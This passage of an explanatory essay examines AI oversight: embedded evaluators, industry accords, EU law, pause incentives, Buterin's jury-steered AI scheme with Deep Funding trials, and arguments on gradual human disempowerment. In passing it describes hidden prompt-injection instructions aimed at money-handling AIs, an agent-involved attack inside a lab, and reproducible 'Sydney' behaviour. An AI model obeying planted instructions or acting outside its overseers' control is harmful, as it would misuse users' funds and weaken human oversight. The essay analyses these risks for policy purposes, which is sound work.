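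An earlier METR study, separate from the embedded team's work, shows what such access can add. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. The two estimates are compatible, but METR, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the models.

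Readers cannot fully check METR's figure either, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this drawback. He says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a government agency could read them in confidence.

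### A voluntary accord and two kinds of law

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to the text, these steps could later become law.

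The accord's commitments are promises for now. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no common method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A federal task force announced on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

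Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, SB 315. A company cannot lawfully abandon an audit that a statute requires when the findings become awkward, as it could with a voluntary one. But an audit only produces a report, so stopping a dangerous system still requires someone with the authority to act on it.

In the EU, the European Commission has authority over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most agents. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

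| Check | Who pays | What the checkers see | Who can stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own reports | The company | Whatever it decides to measure | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits would use their own funds | Much of what staff see | The company |
| White House accord | The company, if it hires the auditor | Whether the company's controls work | The company, overseen by a board committee |
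| EU AI Act | The public | Documents and the model, on demand | The Commission, for the EU market |

The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which limits the Commission's power over incidents like the summer's. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. Withdrawing a product from European customers would not stop an agent inside an American laboratory. The quickest check on such an agent is still a person at the company who sees the problem and has permission to end the run.

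### Pausing alone and pausing together

A company that finds its safeguards inadequate can stop work on its own, and OpenAI did pause some work after the July attack. But a longer pause puts a company behind if its competitors continue. Suppose companies A and B are level and A stops for three months. If AI tools have doubled the pace of research, B makes as much progress in those three months as it would once have made in six. A may lose customers and staff to B, and B, which was less willing to stop, then has the most advanced model.

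The problem can be put in numbers. In this invented example, each figure is the value of the outcome to company A, and B's position is the same in reverse:

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 | 0 |
| A continues | 4 | 1 |

A is better off continuing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down does not solve this, because each would gain by breaking it. They need a penalty for continuing, which normally means a law.

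Suppose instead that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to A, because a serious accident at any company would bring public anger and regulation on all of them. A then prefers to slow down if B does, and to continue if B continues. The companies would mainly need assurance about each other, and outside evaluators could provide some of it by confirming that a competitor has slowed down. Which table is closer to the truth depends on how much executives fear an accident, which outsiders can only guess.

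In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace itself, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and is unwilling to impede an industry that supports the economy and the stock market. Critics also object that a slowdown would delay useful products, possibly including better safeguards. Auto mode, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. This supports exempting safety research from any slowdown, though companies would be tempted to label other work as safety research.

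A second objection is that the companies asking for a slower pace are among the industry's leaders, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could protect the leaders' position and raise prices. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the limits themselves and applying them to every developer above a certain size.

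The objection about other countries is harder to answer. American companies that slow down may lose their lead to foreign developers, whom a national law cannot bind. Amodei's third request is meant to address this, but governments would need a way to check one another's laboratories, and even the companies that have invited evaluators in are still arguing over what those evaluators may see.

METR's November report also gives sceptics a reason to doubt that the calls for a slowdown are sincere, because it found Anthropic speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. According to the first table, a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown but does not expect one would speed up. A company that did not mean what it said would do the same, so the report cannot show whether the calls are sincere.

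## A proposal that people set the aims and machines do the rest

The six researchers inside Anthropic can read only a small part of what they are supposed to check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, addresses this kind of limit in his February 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He proposes that people decide a small number of cases with great care, and that many competing AI systems then try to extend those decisions to thousands of others. The systems that come closest to the human answers on a random sample would earn rewards.

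An organiser at the Ethereum Foundation explains the idea in *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but grades only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that comes closest to her 100 grades supplies the grades for the whole pile. The models are not told which assignments she grades, so they have to grade all of them carefully.

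Buterin wants an open competition because a single AI in charge of money is an obvious target. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), he wrote in September 2025 that people would hide instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever that AI might read them. In a competition, a model that follows such instructions can lose to one that doesn't, provided the jury happens to check a case that contains them.

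The scheme also spares people from writing a formula. Facebook's managers had to decide how many likes a comment was worth, whereas jurors only have to say which of two results is better. The organiser has proposed using the same method to predict which posts on X will receive a Community Note, so that volunteers can look at them sooner.

### What 100 decisions can measure

Suppose a jury decides 100 of 10,000 cases, picked at random, and one system agrees with it on 90 of them. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the agreement in a sample and the agreement across all cases, is

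√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The system's true rate of agreement is therefore probably between 84% and 96%. The same 100 decisions would measure agreement about as well if there were a million cases, which is why the scheme seems to need so little human effort.

But an average can hide a rare and serious failure. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 cases are loan applications from victims of identity theft, and the system gets every one of them wrong. The jury's sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The jury would have to decide roughly 580 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. One such case in the sample would lower the system's score by only one point out of 100, well within the margin of error. To find these cases, someone has to suspect that they exist and add them to the sample on purpose, or look at cases where the competing systems disagree. The second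 method fails if all the systems make the same mistakes.

The organisers may also overestimate how good the winning system is. Suppose 30 systems would each agree with the jury 90% of the time in the long run and make their mistakes independently. There is about an even chance that at least one of them would score 96 or more on the jury's 100 cases, and the organisers would then choose a system that was merely lucky. They could correct the estimate by having the jury decide a second sample of cases once they have chosen the winner.

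None of this tests the jury itself. If the jurors shared the preferences of the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the system that best reproduced those preferences would win.

### Trials with Ethereum's software

Ethereum depends on thousands of free programs, many of which depend on other free programs. Deep Funding, a project that Buterin backed with about $200,000, set out to divide money among them by importance. Jurors saw two programs at a time and said which was more valuable and how many times more. Model builders submitted weights for all the programs.

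*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that in the first full trial, in late 2025, 30 entries competed to assign weights to 45 code repositories, and the organisers divided the money according to the winner's weights. The jury had made between 600 and 700 comparisons; accounts differ on the number.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that two jurors who saw the same pair of core Ethereum programs picked the same one 63% of the time. For the more varied programs further down the chain, they agreed 89% of the time. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, but disagreement between jurors limits how well any model can predict their choices. If each juror gives the more popular answer with probability q, two jurors agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 63% implies that q is about 75%, so even a perfect model of the jury's majority view would match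 an individual juror on only about three-quarters of the comparisons between core programs.

Buterin's idea relies on careful judgements, but the typical juror spent less than three minutes on a pair. The analysis found little sign that longer thinking helped and recommends collecting more decisions, made faster. This is weak evidence against careful thought, because the analysis had no correct answers to compare the judgements with and could only check whether slower jurors answered differently.

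Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors typically rated one program five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing in it. Combined with the other data, that answer gave Solidity about 25% of all the funding. The juror may not have intended this, and the software provided no way to check.

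The result depended on the formula that turns comparisons into weights as well as on the jury. David Gasquez, who took part in the competition, writes in his notes *Deep Funding* that the choice of formula greatly affects who gets paid, and that nobody has a clear process for choosing it. Under the formula used in the pilot, one repository got 30%, which jurors did not think reasonable.

### Who holds the steering wheel

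For the next round, worth $350,000, the organisers let a prediction market set the weights. Traders buy a program's share if they think it is too low, and make money if the jury's later judgements agree with them. The organisers argue that a project bidding up its own share will lose money to better-informed traders.

That depends on how many such traders there are, because the market's prices determine the payments. In the organisers' example, a project is due $35,000. It keeps 80% and passes on the other $7,000 to the programs it relies on. Suppose it raises its share to 100% by buying 10,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents each, and the jury's judgements later make them worth 80 cents each. The project loses $1,000 on the tokens but keeps the extra $7,000. Other traders could push the price back down, but model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades when the organisers reported on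 the round. Gasquez also warns that last-minute manipulation might be profitable.

Jurors were even harder to find than traders. The new jury software was open to almost anyone and Buterin publicised it, yet only about 20 people completed the whole process. Niemerg concludes that motivation was the main obstacle. He suggests funding a project only if someone connected with it serves as a juror. That would bring in people who know the projects' software well, but it would also give many jurors a stake in the result.

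To make the work easier, the software now shows jurors an AI-written summary of each program and an AI's recommendation. Jurors liked the summaries. But the recommendations are based on weights that Gasquez worked out, and the AI has instructions to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time. If jurors tend to accept the recommendations, their answers will move towards one competitor's model, and other models will then earn rewards for resembling it. The organisers could avoid this by asking jurors for their own view before showing them the recommendations.

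A program's maintainers, the people who look after it, get a list of the other programs it uses, with the AI's weights already filled in. They typically correct four to seven entries. One maintainer raised a weight because of planned work that the AI had no information about, much as the screeners in Allegheny County had information that their system lacked. A maintainer without such information may accept the list unchanged.

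A committee of three decides which judgements count, and one of its members also helps run the round. The organisers acknowledge that the committee "holds significant power" and call it a stopgap. The committee is a reasonable defence against careless answers, but it is also the kind of small central group that the scheme was meant to avoid.

The trials show that the mechanism can run and that models can predict some human funding decisions. In an earlier contest, eleven models forecast how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But beating random guessing is easy, and nobody has tested whether Deep Funding spends money better than a committee or an equal split would, though Gasquez asks for this kind of test.

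### If economies, cultures and states no longer need people

Even in a perfect version of Deep Funding, jurors would have a say only because the donors wanted them to have one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human influence over society as a whole has a firmer basis, which AI could remove. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people.

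Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people get it by working. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI can do most work more cheaply than people can, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that do not. More income will then go to the owners of AI, and strikes and boycotts will lose their force.

People could become richer while this happens. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers can buy more than before, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, so firms have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

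Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and act as companions, so an idea could spread because it is easy for machines to reproduce, even if it harms people. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

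States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on income taxes has a reason to educate people and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that depend on oil revenue can be less responsive. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would be in a similar position, even if it continued to hold elections.

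Using one of these systems to repair another can create new problems. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect people from the economy but make them depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Letting the state regulate AI-made culture would give it more control over what voters hear. Companies that profit from AI could also spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion.

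People could collectively lose the ability to change direction even if AI systems never disobeyed and gave each manager, official or customer exactly what they asked for. Buterin's scheme checks whether systems follow a jury, so it offers no protection if the institutions around the jury stop needing one.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Labour's share of income stayed stable through electrification and computers, which suggests that automation alone does not have this effect. Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on their reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to move on to harder ones, whereas AI may do the harder ones too.

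### Resistance before people lose their leverage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, people who see their jobs or freedom threatened will organise, and their resistance will change how AI develops. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who contested the use of AI in a 2023 strike. Workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

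Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and with different results. Fear of advanced AI might also redirect its development before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

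He is right that a forecast should allow for people reacting to it. But his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. As he says, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters could pressure studios because studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of leverage to disappear. If they are right, resistance has to come while employers and governments still depend on people. Differences between countries may not last either, since a government that limits AI could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

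Jedlička does not claim to predict the outcome. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that societies may fail to correct themselves in the future even though they have done so in the past.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason for optimism in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. A new model may appear suddenly, but companies then have to build products around it, and customers and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production around them.

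On this view, institutions have time to adapt. Besides making the AI itself trustworthy, people can keep control through measures such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic limits like the trading halts that exchanges set in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies that lose control of their systems would face accidents, lawsuits and regulation.

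Slow change doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, since a loss of influence could also take decades. The two sides really disagree about whether human supervision will remain worth paying for. Programming gives some early evidence. At the software company that set out to double its output, human review declined markedly in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, so the company may have kept control with less human effort. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people left the process because they slowed it down. One company cannot settle the matter, but review declined faster there than the history of the electric motor would suggest.

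### Dividing power among four kinds of actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems already exercise power when they screen job applicants or decide on loans, but do not claim that AI is conscious or should have the rights of a person. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell about events), authoritative and physical. The four actors would check one another, much as courts, parliaments and governments do under a constitution.

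This way of looking at AI can reveal problems that case-by-case rules miss. A credit bureau might treat each applicant lawfully and still determine what every bank in the country believes about its customers. Buterin also wants to spread power, but among competing AI systems. If most of those systems were built on the same few models, as the Bank of England fears trading programs could be, they would compete less than they appeared to.

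However, if the law treated AI as a separate actor, a company could blame its system for the company's own choices. A company that trains a system, runs it and profits from it is hardly a separate power from that system. More generally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the power that lets a state restrain companies also lets companies capture the state. Dividing power helps only if each party can refuse the others something they need, so ordinary people would again need leverage. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

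### Evidence against each view

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Buterin: a small jury can steer many AI systems | On new cases, the winning systems do no better than a simple rule, or independent reviewers prefer a committee's decisions |
| Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence when their work is not needed | Labour's share of income falls far and stays low, yet voters and consumers still get their way against powerful companies |
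| Jedlička: conflict and differences between countries will change the path | Large job losses meet little effective resistance, and different political systems end up in much the same place |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption is slow and control stays feasible | Firms quickly hand over important decisions, and those with weak controls gain customers without paying for their failures |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues: AI should count as a fourth actor | Existing law on companies and products restrains the same systems equally well, or the new category makes it harder to hold companies liable |

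Oil states offer a partial test of the second position. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that does not come from taxing citizens. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the government, so the state has continued to depend on them.

Rising wages in the next few years would not settle the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues present one simplified model in which wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. They therefore suggest tracking other signs as well, such as how much AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. That share would be hard to measure, because a company may believe that its managers are deciding when the software is, as the ICO found in recruitment.
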